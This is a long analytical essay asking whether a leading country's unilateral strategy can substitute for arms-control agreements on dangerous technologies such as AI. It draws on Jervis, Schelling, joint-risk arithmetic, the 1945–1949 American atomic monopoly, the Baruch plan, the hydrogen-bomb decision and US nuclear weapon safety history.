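# Whether a national strategy for a dangerous technology can replace international treaties

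## What the national strategy promises and what treaties do

A country that leads in a dangerous technology can limit the danger in two broad ways. It can follow a national strategy, which it carries out alone. Under such a strategy, private investors fund the technology, strict domestic rules keep it safe, and the country's products and example influence other countries. Or it can seek negotiated limits, which are restrictions that two or more states agree to accept, whether or not the agreement is legally binding. Governments first faced this choice over nuclear weapons after 1945 and now face it over artificial intelligence (AI). Most have combined the two approaches. However, a government with a comfortable lead may conclude that it does not need to negotiate, because its own policy will achieve whatever a treaty could.

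### The case for acting alone

The argument for a national strategy starts with the advantages of private funding. Companies competing for customers can raise capital and change or abandon a design without waiting for a legislature to vote a budget, and when a project fails, investors bear most of the loss. Lamberth and Scharre point out in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that private companies and research organizations already do most AI development, unlike the development of some military technologies. A state that tried to run such an industry itself, or held it back while diplomats negotiated, could lose the lead that gives it influence over the technology.

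On this view, safety is a matter of quality control, meaning the standards, tests, audits and safety devices that a country applies to its own technology. None of these requires a rival's consent. A regulator can enter a domestic plant, order changes, and rewrite the rule a year later when engineers have learned more. A lead also gives a country time to be cautious. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, offers a theoretical reason for this, although his subject was military security in general. He argued that states that can survive being cheated or attacked by surprise have a margin for error, so they need not match every weapon a rival builds in peacetime or react to the first ambiguous sign of a threat.

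The strategy relies on soft power for influence abroad. The political scientist Joseph Nye introduced the term in 1990 for getting others to follow through attraction, example or a wish to share in the technology, without force or threat. Nye also distinguished soft power from payment, so a heavily subsidized export is a mixed case. A country that buys a reactor or an AI system often adopts the seller's technical standards, trains its engineers on them, and depends on the seller for parts or updates. American officials have made this argument for AI. Kratsios (2026), in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, offered partner nations infrastructure from American companies on the terms "They build it; it's yours." According to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026), the White House hopes to shape global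 norms by staying technologically ahead.

One argument against treaties is that states can cheat on them. Germany and Japan both cheated on their arms limits between the world wars, as Maurer (2018) recalls in *The Purposes of Arms Control*. If nobody can check a limit, it binds only the states that choose to honor it. Lamberth and Scharre note that domestic institutions make democracies somewhat more likely to keep complying with a treaty after an opponent has broken it. Loose wording can do as much damage as cheating. Before the First World War, states had banned only projectiles that released poison gas, so Germany's first large chlorine attack, which used canisters, was technically permissible.

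Treaties also become outdated quickly when the technology is changing. The economist Thomas Schelling, who supported arms control, made this point in *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization* (2005, first published in 1960). He described how new findings made a nuclear test ban look harder to police from one conference to the next, and he thought negotiators should expect the same in every case. Even a standard textbook, Larsen and Wirtz's *Arms Control and Cooperative Security* (2009), calls arms control "a high-stakes gamble" because it makes a country's safety depend in part on the cooperation of the state it fears.

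The United States took this position on AI at the United Nations in September 2026. MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council* reports that White House technology official Michael Kratsios told the Security Council that sovereign nations and responsible companies, not a global regulator, would secure a prosperous future.

### The security dilemma

Even if every step of that argument is sound, the strategy could still fail because rivals respond to it. Jervis gave the classic account of this problem, the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes to be safer make its rival less safe, so both arm. A homeowner can put bars on the windows without threatening the neighbors, but states can rarely protect themselves so harmlessly. Before the First World War, Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but any navy of that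 size could also raid coasts and cut off trade. The Germans knew that this left their colonies and merchant ships vulnerable, almost regardless of Britain's intentions.

Jervis used two games to work out the logic. In the Stag Hunt, hunters who cooperate all eat well, but if one leaves to chase a rabbit, the others get nothing. Every hunter would rather cooperate, and deserts only for fear that another will. Similarly, states may all prefer mutual disarmament, but each fares worst if it is disarmed while others arm. Cooperation is harder in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each side most wants to arm while the other does not. In a single round, the only rational move is to arm, but cooperation becomes possible if the same players meet repeatedly with no known end.

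Much of the dispute over national strategies depends on what governments believe would happen to the winner of a race to develop the technology. A government that believes the winner will take everything has a motive to race even if its rival would gladly stop. If both governments believe the technology could ruin the winner as well as the loser, they keep racing mostly because they distrust each other, and diplomacy and inspection can reduce that distrust.

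Jervis's analysis also weakens the claim that a lead provides safety. He argued that a margin for error helps everyone when it comes from something passive, such as defensible borders or size. But when a state is secure because it is stronger than most others, it can use that security as a base from which to exploit them, and the more vulnerable states will become fearful and arm. So the lead that lets one country take its time may make the next country hurry. The best situation, he thought, was one in which a state would lose little if its partner cheated but a great deal in the long run if cooperation broke down.

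He also found a small example of planners missing the alternative in a 1903 British army memorandum, which compared the possible outcomes if Britain or Russia built a railway near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If only one country built, that country gained; if both built, they would spend a good deal of money and end up level. The memorandum therefore favored building, but it left out the case in which neither country built. A government that rules out negotiation in advance also leaves out the option of mutual restraint.

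### What an agreement adds

The most obvious advantage of an agreement over a national strategy is that it also limits the rival. A safety rule in one country has no force in another, while an agreed ceiling or ban applies to both. Larsen and Wirtz say one main reason states accept the risks of an agreement is that negotiation can make them secure with fewer weapons than each would build if it decided alone. The limits can also favor the stronger side. In the naval agreements between the world wars, the United States and Britain held Japan to six units of naval strength for every ten of their own. Maurer calls this arms control for advantage, one of three purposes that states pursue, often all at once, along with disarmament and stability. A leading country that sees treaties only as limits on itself overlooks the possibility of using one to preserve its lead, though a rival that resents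 the terms has more reason to evade them, as Japan did.

Verification, meaning the ways in which one party checks what another has built or done, partly answers the objection about cheating. No inspection system finds everything, and there may be a verification gap, something that matters to security but that the available methods cannot detect. States also hesitate to admit inspectors, since an inspection thorough enough to reassure a rival may show it where to strike. An imperfect check can still be useful. If it reveals a serious violation early enough for the honest party to react, cheating does that party less harm. This should reduce the fear of being exploited, which Jervis regarded as the strongest force driving the security dilemma.

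Agreements can also provide a procedure for disputes, such as a standing commission where one government can ask another to explain something odd. *Arms Races and Cooperation*, a study of arms races that did not end in war, lists four sources of uncertainty between rivals: deliberate misrepresentation, imperfect intelligence, problems of interpretation and problems of control. Inspectors can help with the first two, but governments need a way to talk to each other about the others. Germany and Britain both began the Second World War hoping to spare each other's cities. According to Lamberth and Scharre, this restraint held until August 1940, when German bombers flew off course and hit central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin in return, and Hitler responded with the Blitz. Perhaps no commission could have worked between two countries at war, but a dispute procedure is meant to handle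 mistakes of this kind in peacetime.

Finally, leaving an international agreement is slower and more visible than changing a domestic policy. Arms treaties commonly require some months' notice and a statement of reasons, which gives the other parties time to prepare and object. A government that withdraws also loses its right to inspect and releases its rival from the limit. None of this can stop a government that is determined to leave. Leaders cannot bind their successors, as Jervis observed, and some major treaties worked for years and then collapsed.

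The Acronym Institute calls an arms control agreement formal if it is legally binding and informal if it is not, even if it is written down. Lamberth and Scharre find that this legal status has had little effect on whether agreements last, since states have broken binding treaties and kept informal understandings. They attribute compliance to reciprocity, the fear that a rival will answer a violation in kind. They cite James Morrow's study of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991, in which a violation by one side almost always brought violations by the other. A written text still helps because it defines what counts as a violation.

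Their survey also finds that limits succeed most often for weapons that are not especially valuable. States gave up chemical weapons far more readily than nuclear weapons, which are much more terrible but also much more useful politically. A technology that promises decisive power will probably increase both the demand for limits and the resistance to them.

### Restraint without a signature

Treaties are only one form of restraint between rivals. This broader view goes back to *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), by Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin. Michael Krepon, in Arms Control Wonk's *Heroes of Arms Control* (2019), calls it the most important book on the subject. Schelling and Halperin described arms control as an enlargement of military strategy, based on the recognition that the military relation between potential enemies is "not one of pure conflict and opposition".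 Enemies share an interest in avoiding a war that neither wants, in lowering the costs and risks of the arms competition, and in limiting the scope and violence of a war if one comes. Arms control in this sense includes unilateral steps and tacit understandings as well as negotiated agreements, and it does not have to reduce the number of weapons.

Schelling's 1960 essay gives examples of informal understandings between the United States and the Soviet Union. Their bombers on patrol kept to certain lines, which each side showed the other by how it flew. The two countries did not jam each other's military communications. They had also stopped testing nuclear weapons for a time without a signed agreement, each presumably expecting that the other would resume if it did. These understandings did not depend on trust, and Schelling thought that honestly admitting distrust made them easier to reach.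 He compared them to the customs of ancient despots, who exchanged hostages and drank from the same glass.

Other writers define arms control more narrowly. Arms Control Wonk's *Defining Arms Control* (2009) presents Schelling and Halperin's definition alongside that of Robert Bowie, who defined arms control as an agreement among several powers to regulate some part of their military capability. An encyclopedia entry, *Arms Control and Arms Race*, calls unilateral arms control "an oxymoron", though it acknowledges that a state may take a first step alone in the hope that others will follow. The disagreement is narrower than the wording suggests, because Schelling also counted a country's restraint as arms control only if it had some connection with the other side's restraint.

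That connection separates the national strategy from reciprocal unilateral measures, which are cuts or pauses that each side announces on its own, expecting the other to match them. A country that tightens its safety rules whatever its rival does is practicing quality control, but if it halts a test program and makes clear that it will resume when the rival tests, it is practicing arms control in Schelling's sense, whether or not there is a written agreement. A government can therefore refuse every treaty and still offer restraint, provided it wants the rival's restraint in return and makes sure the rival understands the offer.

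Schelling acknowledged that tacit restraint is demanding. In a formal negotiation the parties can agree on a text without agreeing on much else, but in an informal one, he wrote, "the spirit bears most of the burden". The limits have to be simple and obvious, preferably all-or-nothing, since two governments acting separately are unlikely to choose the same complicated exception. Each must also be able to see what the other is doing. During the test pause the United States had no right to inspect Soviet territory, and Schelling conceded that it could not be sure the Soviet Union was refraining from tests that were easy to disguise. Tacit restraint suits bombers and large explosions, but it is much harder to arrange for work inside a closed building.

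### Four tasks

Donald Brennan, who edited another of the founding books of 1961, sensibly proposed that any control measure should reduce existing hazards by more than the risk it introduces. It is fair to hold a national strategy to the same standard, but we must first decide which hazards to consider. Four tasks cover most of what governments have wanted from national strategies or treaties, for both nuclear technology and AI.

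The national strategy ought to do best at preventing accidents at home, because the government has legal authority over everyone involved. The evidence is the record of accidents and near misses, and whether operators followed the rules when doing so was expensive. Treaties contribute less here, apart from helping countries exchange methods.

A country acting alone has a harder time limiting what its rivals build. It can hope that its example will persuade them or that its lead will discourage them from competing, whereas an agreement can set a numerical limit. Either approach should be judged against what the rivals would otherwise have built. Nobody can observe that directly, so claims that either approach limited a rival need more care than claims about accidents.

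Soft power looks most promising for stopping the technology from spreading to others, since a supplier can offer access to it in exchange for promises about its use. But the same exports may carry the knowledge a buyer needs to go further. Negotiated limits have to cover many states, and Lamberth and Scharre find that agreements work better the fewer countries they need.

The remaining task is to give each side reliable knowledge of the other. A state can do some of this with national technical means, which are the satellites, sensors and listening posts it uses to watch another state without that state's help. Inspections and data exchanges can reveal what satellites cannot. Failure at this task undermines the others, because a government that overestimates its rival will race against a threat that does not exist, and a government in a race has less time to test what it builds.

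### Two countries and one risk

A short calculation shows why a country that cares only about its own safety still has a stake in its rival's methods. Suppose that two countries each run a program that could cause a disaster large enough to harm both of them. Over some period the first program causes one with probability p and the second with probability q, and the two events are independent. Each country escapes only if both programs avoid disaster, which has a probability of (1 − p)(1 − q). The joint risk, the chance of at least one disaster, is therefore

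1 − (1 − p)(1 − q).

Suppose, for illustration, that p is 5% and q is 10%. The joint risk is then 1 − 0.95 × 0.90, or 14.5%. If the first country makes its own program five times safer, cutting p to 1%, the joint risk falls to 10.9%, a reduction of only about a quarter. Even if it cut p to zero, the 10% risk from the other country would remain.

| Situation | p | q | Joint risk |
|---|---|---|---|
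| Starting point | 5% | 10% | 14.5% |
| First country improves, rival does not change | 1% | 10% | 10.9% |
| First country becomes perfectly safe | 0% | 10% | 10.0% |
| Both countries halve their risk | 2.5% | 5% | 7.4% |
| First country improves, rival copies its methods | 1% | 5% | 6.0% |
| First country improves, rival hurries to catch up | 1% | 15% | 15.9% |

Moderately reducing the risk in both countries lowers the total risk more than eliminating it in one. The total also rises as the technology spreads to more countries. If the first two countries' programs carry risks of 1% (p) and 10% (q), a third program with a 10% risk of its own would raise the total from 10.9% to 19.8%.

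The formula treats q as a fixed number, but the first country's actions may raise or lower it. This is the formula's main weakness as a guide to policy. The rival may copy the safer methods, either because they are published or because its own engineers want them. The national strategy would then reduce both risks without any negotiation, as its supporters hope. Or the rival may cut corners to keep up with a competitor that is pulling ahead. It would not have to cut many to cancel the first country's gain, because once p is down to 1%, a rise in q from 10% to about 13.6% brings the joint risk back to where it started.

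## The American atomic monopoly, 1945–1949

The United States was the first country to face this choice. It tested an atomic bomb in July 1945, dropped two on Japan that August, and was the only country with atomic bombs for the next four years. During that time it tried both approaches, using secrecy laws and uranium purchases to keep other countries from getting the bomb while its diplomats at the United Nations offered to put the technology under international ownership. Neither effort stopped the Soviet Union from building its own bomb, which it tested in 1949.

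### Secrecy and uranium

Congress set the terms of the monopoly in August 1946 with the *Atomic Energy Act*, which created a five-member Atomic Energy Commission and made it the owner of all fissionable material, meaning the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction. The Commission also owned every plant that could make enough of this material for a bomb, though companies could run the plants under contract. This public ownership differs from the privately funded strategy that American officials now favor for AI, but the case still tests whether a leading country can hold on to a dangerous technology through its own laws and purchases.

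The Act restricted all data on making atomic weapons, producing fissionable material or using it for power, unless the Commission chose to release it. Anyone who passed on such data with intent to injure the United States could face the death penalty. The Act also barred the exchange of information on industrial uses with any other nation until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. A later treaty would override the Act wherever the two conflicted. On paper, at least, secrecy would last only until an international agreement replaced it.

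The Act gave the government ample power to prevent accidents at home. The Commission could inspect its contractors, set safety standards and take material back from anyone who ignored them. The weakness was that the Commission both produced the material and decided whether production was safe.

The Act did less well at stopping the bomb from spreading, and the first country it pushed toward its own program was Britain, an ally. British scientists had helped to build the American bomb, and Prime Minister Clement Attlee had been pressing President Truman for further cooperation since August 1945. The Act ended those hopes, according to *What's the Context?* (2022), on the British government's history blog. American officials also argued that a nuclear plant in Britain would be insecure and would conflict with the proposals for international control. On 8 January 1947 a small committee of ministers,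 meeting without those responsible for spending, decided to develop a bomb anyway, though the country could not afford it. Britain tested its first bomb on 3 October 1952, according to Atomic Archive's *Britain Goes Nuclear*.

The Act was probably not the only reason Britain built its own bomb. When Winston Churchill told Parliament in November 1945 that Britain should make atomic bombs, nobody challenged him. But withholding the information did not stop Britain, which had its own trained scientists, and Washington lost much of its influence over their work. Congress loosened the rules slightly in October 1951, when *Public Law 235* (1951) allowed certain restricted data to be shared with other nations.

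Uranium looked easier to control than knowledge. In 1944 the United States and Britain set up the Combined Development Trust to buy up the world's uranium ore, most of which came from the Belgian Congo. Its chairman was General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, the wartime program that built the bomb. The Trust tried to control a technology through its scarcest input, as the United States later did with AI chips.

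In a secret memorandum of December 1945, Groves (1945) reported that the Trust's countries controlled 97% of the output of the countries then producing uranium. But he also reported that Sweden held 40% of the large lower-grade deposits that miners could soon exploit. The Soviet Union and Argentina held 65% of the remaining low-grade ore, which might be usable in ten years or more if cost were ignored. Groves thought complete control of the world's uranium was impossible. He discounted the Soviet deposits because Moscow could not use them "unless costs of production are completely disregarded," but Stalin was willing to disregard the costs.

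### How long the monopoly would last

American decisions about diplomacy and demobilization depended on a guess about how long the Soviet Union would need to build an atomic bomb. *How Long Until Armageddon?*, by the historian Michael Gordin, collects officials' and scientists' guesses, and the table below converts some of them into calendar years. The CIA's 1946 forecast comes from *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury 2005), and its 1948 forecast from *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (CIA 1948).

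| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Expected date of a Soviet bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Groves | September 1945 | 1952–55, at a normal peacetime pace |
| Leo Szilard, physicist | October 1945 | About 1951 |
| Groves | November 1945 | 1960–65, if the work was completely secret |
| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 1946 | About 1951 |
| CIA | October 1946 | 1950–53 |
| CIA | July 1948 | Most probably mid-1953; mid-1950 at the earliest |
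| **First Soviet test** | | **29 August 1949** |

The physicists had met leading Soviet colleagues before the war and thought them as able as the scientists at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the American bomb. Groves put more weight on industry. *Industrial Hubris* (Houghton, 2014) describes how Groves questioned the companies that had built the American plants. An official of the chemical company DuPont, which had once built an ammonia plant in Moscow, told him that Soviet workers let machinery pound itself to pieces. The vice president of Union Carbide thought the Soviets would need at least ten years to copy its plant for separating uranium, including five to develop the fine barriers inside it. In 1948 Groves told magazine readers that a Soviet bomb would take more than a decade even if the United States had mailed Moscow the complete blueprints.

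Gordin points out that the people with the most access to secret information generally expected the Soviet bomb to take longest. Groves knew that he had cornered the uranium market, and most of the scientists did not. The forecasts did not improve with study. The CIA began with a range of 1950 to 1953 and then, as Steury shows, increasingly favored 1953. Its analysts repeated that date on 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviet test in Kazakhstan. According to Burr (2009), they did so again in September, three days before Truman announced the test.

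### What the forecasts missed

According to Burr, espionage saved the Soviet program a year or two. Its scientific head, Igor Kurchatov, drew up requests for technical information. He and a few colleagues evaluated what Klaus Fuchs and other agents sent back, according to a Wilson Center history of the spy networks. Fuchs, a physicist on the British team at Los Alamos, had passed on his most valuable material before Congress enacted its penalties. Groves knew more than anyone in Washington about Soviet spying on his project, yet Gordin finds no sign that he allowed for it. In July 1950, months after Fuchs confessed, the CIA still thought the spying had not helped Moscow.

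The analysts also underestimated the Soviet supply of uranium ore. They had good reason to consider uranium the bottleneck, since Soviet ore often contained only 1% or 2% uranium, while the best ore under American control contained more than 50%. But they based their estimate of Soviet reserves on prewar geological surveys. By 1946 Soviet miners were working deposits in the Urals that these surveys had missed, and trains had carried ore from Czechoslovakia to a uranium plant near Moscow.

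American intelligence had evidence that its estimate was wrong. In early 1947 a source inside a chemical works at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant was shipping 30 tons of distilled calcium to the Soviet Union every month. The United States produced three to five tons a year. The only plausible use for so much calcium of such purity was to make uranium metal, and there was enough to make as much as 60 tons of it a month. In June 1947 the CIA's analysts acknowledged that the shipments suggested two large plutonium reactors, but they concluded that the Soviets probably had only a small pilot reactor, because they believed known Soviet uranium reserves could not support a project of that size. Steury thinks the analysts, most of whom were scientists, may have been uncomfortable with information from spies.

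The largest error was underestimating how much Stalin would sacrifice for the bomb. Groves had considered what the Soviet economy could manage under normal conditions, but Stalin launched a crash program in August 1945, while his country was still in ruins. He could put the bomb ahead of civilian needs without fear of unrest, and he took industrial equipment from Central and Eastern Europe. His scientists also knew from Hiroshima that a bomb would work, which the Americans had not known when they began. Houghton calls Groves's mistake mirror-imaging, the assumption that a rival will do things the way one's own country did.

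The obstacles Groves named were nevertheless real. Gordin finds that the shortage of uranium and the state of heavy industry slowed the Soviets more than the physics did, so the Trust's purchases probably delayed the Soviet bomb, though nobody can say by how much. The monopoly could delay the bomb somewhat but not prevent it, and American officials planned for a delay about twice as long as the actual one.

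The United States was better at detecting the first Soviet nuclear test than at predicting it. In 1947 General Dwight Eisenhower, then the army's chief of staff, ordered its air arm to detect foreign nuclear explosions. On 3 September 1949 a weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska picked up radioactive dust on its filters. The detection system had already raised 111 alerts, all with natural causes such as earthquakes. This time more flights, rainwater samples and laboratory analysis pointed to a plutonium bomb, and Truman announced the test on 23 September. The announcement probably stunned Stalin, who had wanted to keep the test secret so that the Americans would not speed up their own program.

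These national technical means could detect a nuclear explosion but could not count the Soviets' remaining bombs. American intelligence had underestimated the Soviet program for years and now overestimated it. In October 1949 the US Air Force judged that Soviet bombers could already deliver atomic weapons to the northwestern United States. Burr notes that the Soviet Union had only a handful of deliverable weapons at the end of 1951. The Soviet test also helped prompt NSC 68, an April 1950 government paper calling for a massive increase in military spending. Through its spies, Moscow had known far more about the American program than Washington knew about the Soviet one, but this knowledge did not reassure either side.

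### The offer of international control

The alternative to keeping a monopoly was an international agreement. In January 1946 the United Nations created its own Atomic Energy Commission, and the US State Department set up a committee under Dean Acheson to prepare a proposal. The committee turned to five consultants led by David Lilienthal, who had run a large federal power agency. The most influential was J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos. In March they produced *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), which became known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report.

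The consultants doubted that inspectors could police a simple ban. A country can use the same ore and many of the same plants for electricity or for bombs, so an inspector at a national plant would have to judge what its owners intended. In their report, the consultants proposed taking the dangerous work away from governments. An international Atomic Development Authority would own or lease the world's uranium and thorium, run the plants that produced fissionable material, and release small amounts for peaceful uses. Anyone else who mined uranium would be breaking the rules whatever their purpose, so inspectors would no longer have to judge intentions.

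Under the plan, the United States would lose its lead. Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* reproduces the consultants' reply that the American monopoly was bound to end and international control would only end it sooner. The strength of this argument depended on how long officials expected the monopoly to last. They had good reason to trade it for a lasting agreement if they expected it to last five years, but could wait if they expected twenty.

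Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal. Baruch's speech of 14 June 1946, reproduced in full in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), kept most of the report's design. The new Authority would start by surveying the world's uranium and thorium and bringing them under its control. It would manage all production of fissionable material in dangerous quantities. It alone could do research on atomic explosives, because it would need to know the field better than anyone else to recognize misuse. Plants and stockpiles would be spread around the world. National laboratories could do less dangerous work under license, and the Authority's inspectors would have the right to enter and leave every country.

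Baruch's main addition was punishment for violators. He warned that a country that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within twelve months. Because this left little time for debate, he argued, penalties had to be swift and certain. Under the UN Charter, each of the five permanent members of the Security Council could veto action against itself, and Baruch insisted that violators of this agreement have no veto.

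The plan would take effect in stages. The United States would stop making bombs, dispose of its existing ones and hand over its full technical knowledge only once the control system was working and the penalties were in place. Until then, other countries would open their mines and laboratories to the Authority while the United States kept its weapons.

The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, responded five days later by proposing the opposite order, with disarmament first. *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, a newspaper report from the time in the Papers Past archive, summarized his draft convention. States would outlaw the production and use of atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks within three months. Within six months, each would pass laws setting severe penalties for violators within its own borders. The Security Council, with its veto intact, would deal with governments that broke the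 convention. Gromyko considered the American emphasis on inspection greatly exaggerated. Only the United States had any stocks, and it would have had to destroy them before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was building.

### Why the talks failed

*The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, by the historian David Holloway for the Wilson Center, describes correspondence of Stalin's that shows the Soviet position shifting slightly. In October 1946 a scientific adviser to the Soviet delegation complained that the Soviet Union appeared to oppose verification altogether. In November Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international control with special inspection bodies, but he wanted them within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto. At the end of December the UN commission adopted a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union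 and Poland abstaining. The plan still needed the approval of the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could block it, and debate continued into 1948 without result.

Many historians doubt that any terms could have succeeded. Stalin had ordered the crash program ten months before Baruch spoke, and Holloway thinks Soviet diplomats mainly wanted to deny the United States a political victory. Forty years later Gromyko wrote that he was certain Stalin would never have given up building his own bomb. International ownership would also have brought foreign officials into Soviet mines and laboratories, which a government as secretive as Stalin's would have found hard to accept on any schedule.

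Others place more of the blame on the American terms. Boudreaux and colleagues, reviewed in Hatz's (2025) *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance. Many delegates disliked the veto clause from the start, and Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that they privately called it "unrealistic." The Truman administration may not have believed in its offer either. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, find that by mid-1946 the administration had given up whatever hope it had in international control. Congress passed its secrecy law that August, while the talks were still under way.

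Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure overdetermined, meaning that it had more than enough causes. Gromyko's recollection supports this, because he added that Stalin understood Truman would not give up atomic weapons either. There is strong evidence that Stalin wanted a bomb on any terms, and better American terms would probably not have prevented a Soviet bomb, though they might have tested Soviet intentions more fairly. Under either plan, one side would have been dangerously exposed if the other cheated during the first stages. Both plans also tried to abolish the world's most valuable weapon in a single agreement, and limits on weapons that valuable have the worst record. The episode shows how hard this agreement was to reach, but not how well it would have worked, since no agreement took effect.

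### The hydrogen bomb

The Soviet test soon led to another choice about restraint, this time over the hydrogen bomb. Some American physicists and officials wanted a crash program to build one. It would use an atomic explosion to fuse hydrogen and could be hundreds of times more powerful than the bomb dropped on Hiroshima. The Atomic Energy Commission asked for an opinion from its General Advisory Committee of scientists, chaired by Oppenheimer. In late October 1949 all eight members present advised against the program.

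They disagreed about whether American restraint should depend on what other countries did. Six of them, including Oppenheimer, thought the United States should never build the hydrogen bomb, and hoped that its example would help to limit the destructiveness of war. Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi proposed that the United States invite other countries to join it in a pledge not to develop the bomb, and that its own commitment depend on their response. Only Fermi and Rabi were proposing a negotiated limit, though a very simple one.

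Fermi and Rabi's pledge needed no inspectors. They argued that a country would have to test such a weapon before it could rely on it, and that other countries could very probably detect the test by physical means already available. American aircraft had detected a much smaller explosion only weeks earlier. The pledge was far easier to verify than Baruch's plan, which required access to every uranium mine in the world. But nobody outside the Soviet Union could see the years of laboratory work that came before a test. Fermi and Rabi replied that the American stockpile of atomic bombs would be enough to retaliate if a rival broke the pledge.

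Truman decided to build the hydrogen bomb, against his advisers' recommendation, on 31 January 1950, four days after Fuchs signed a confession in London. He reportedly asked whether the Russians could build it, and when officials said yes, he concluded that he had no choice. His reasoning, like that in the British memorandum of 1903 about a railway in Persia, left out the possibility that neither side would build, and he never proposed the pledge not to build it to Moscow.

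The United States tested its first hydrogen device on 1 November 1952, with a yield of about ten megatons. The Soviet Union followed on 12 August 1953 with a device of a different design that produced about 400 kilotons, and it did not test a weapon of the more powerful type until November 1955. The American lead was therefore longer than the "scant nine months" described by the CIA's historians, who are quoted in the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project*. American aircraft collected debris from the 1953 explosion and scientists identified signs of fusion in it, so Fermi and Rabi were right that a test would be hard to hide.

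Stalin might not have kept such a pledge. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb and later became a dissident, wrote that nothing could have dissuaded Stalin from pursuing the hydrogen bomb, because he would have seen American restraint as either a trick or a weakness. Sakharov's group had begun work in 1948, before Truman's decision. The American physicist Herbert York, who directed a weapons laboratory in the 1950s, thought the United States could have risked waiting for a Soviet test before starting in earnest. He argued that it would have built its own hydrogen bomb soon afterward, and that in the meantime it would have had a much larger stock of atomic bombs.

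## Safety at home in American nuclear weapons and power plants

Preventing accidents at home should be the easiest of the four tasks for a country acting alone, and the United States has worked at it for more than seventy years. The government has kept control of the weapons, while private companies have owned most of the power reactors, under federal rules and, since 1979, their own inspection system. No American weapon has ever accidentally produced a nuclear explosion, and no American power reactor has melted down since 1979. Luck contributed to this record, and the American rules did not apply to reactors and arsenals abroad.

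### Preventing an accidental explosion

The first American bombs were fairly safe to carry because crews kept the nuclear core separate until shortly before use. In the late 1950s designers switched to bombs with the core already sealed inside the explosives. These bombs were always ready to use, but a crash or fire might set one off. The explosives in such a bomb work by squeezing the core evenly from all sides. Designers therefore aimed for one-point safety, meaning that if the explosives go off at a single point, the uneven squeeze produces almost no nuclear energy. The American standard allows at most a one-in-a-million chance that such an accident produces a nuclear yield greater than four pounds of TNT.

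One-point safety does not help if a short circuit fires all the detonators together, as the crew would in wartime. Weaver's *One in a Million, Given the Accident* describes how officials tried to decide how much of this risk to accept. An early Defense Department study assumed that the public would tolerate accidental explosions about as often as major natural disasters. A second study estimated that if crews loaded the weapons onto aircraft, the chance of a hydrogen bomb going off in any decade was one in five. In 1968 Carl Walske, the defense secretary's assistant for atomic energy, set much stricter limits for every weapon. The chance of faulty components causing a nuclear explosion could be no more than one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime under normal conditions, and no more than one in a million in an accident.

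Because nobody can test a one-in-a-million failure rate by crashing a million bombs, engineers at Sandia, the laboratory responsible for the weapons' electrical and safety parts, combined several barriers. If two independent barriers each fail once in a thousand accidents, both fail together once in a million. This calculation is valid only if no single accident can defeat both barriers, which is harder to ensure in a more complicated weapon. One kind of barrier is a switch that passes only a complex signal that stray electricity is very unlikely to produce. Another is a part that melts early in a fire, disabling the weapon before its other barriers fail.

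The older bombs had much weaker protection. On 24 January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two hydrogen bombs fell out. One came down by parachute. A Sandia engineer later concluded that the accident had disabled or triggered three of its four safety mechanisms, leaving one low-voltage switch to prevent an explosion. Short circuits or human error had sometimes put switches of the same type in the wrong position. The other bomb hit the ground in free fall. According to the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014), the impact turned its switch to "armed" but broke the contacts needed to fire the bomb.

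In January 1966 another B-52 collided with its refueling tanker over Palomares, in Spain. The conventional explosives in two of its four bombs went off, and the United States removed about 1,400 tons of contaminated soil and vegetation. Two years later a B-52 crashed near the Thule air base in Greenland, and fire destroyed all four of its bombs. Neither accident caused a nuclear explosion, which is what one-point safety should achieve, although a handful of accidents cannot confirm a probability of one in a million. The day after the Thule crash, the United States permanently ended the patrols that had kept armed bombers in the air around the clock, which probably reduced the risk more than any device then available.

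### Military resistance and coded locks

The armed services often resisted safety devices, because a part that blocks an accidental explosion may also block an intended one. When Sandia proposed an extra switch for missile warheads in the late 1950s, the Army objected that it would make the warheads less reliable. The services were sometimes right about a device. In 1959 General Thomas Power, who commanded the bombers, disliked the cords that pulled out the bombs' safety pins, and at Goldsboro those cords pulled out the pins as the aircraft broke up.

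In the mid-1970s a formal review found that nobody could predict how likely the weapons were to explode in certain accidents. Senior officials chose to do more studies and improve the stockpile gradually, because no weapon had yet gone off by accident. Sandia's experts found this disturbing and prepared new studies, which identified four types of weapon that needed urgent attention. The Defense Department accepted their recommendations in principle in 1979. By 1990, only half of the weapons had the modern safety design that engineers had first recommended more than twenty years earlier.

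Permissive action links are meant to prevent a different danger, unauthorized use. They are coded locks that stop a crew from arming a weapon until a higher command sends the code. In June 1962 President Kennedy's memorandum *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962) ordered them for all American nuclear weapons stationed with NATO commands. Allied forces were to use some of these weapons in a war, so the locks also helped to stop control of the bomb from spreading. The Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) put off a decision on long-range missiles in the United States until officials had considered a feasibility report. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, later said that missile crews had used a code of eight zeros until 1977, but the Air Force told Congress that such a code had never enabled a missile.

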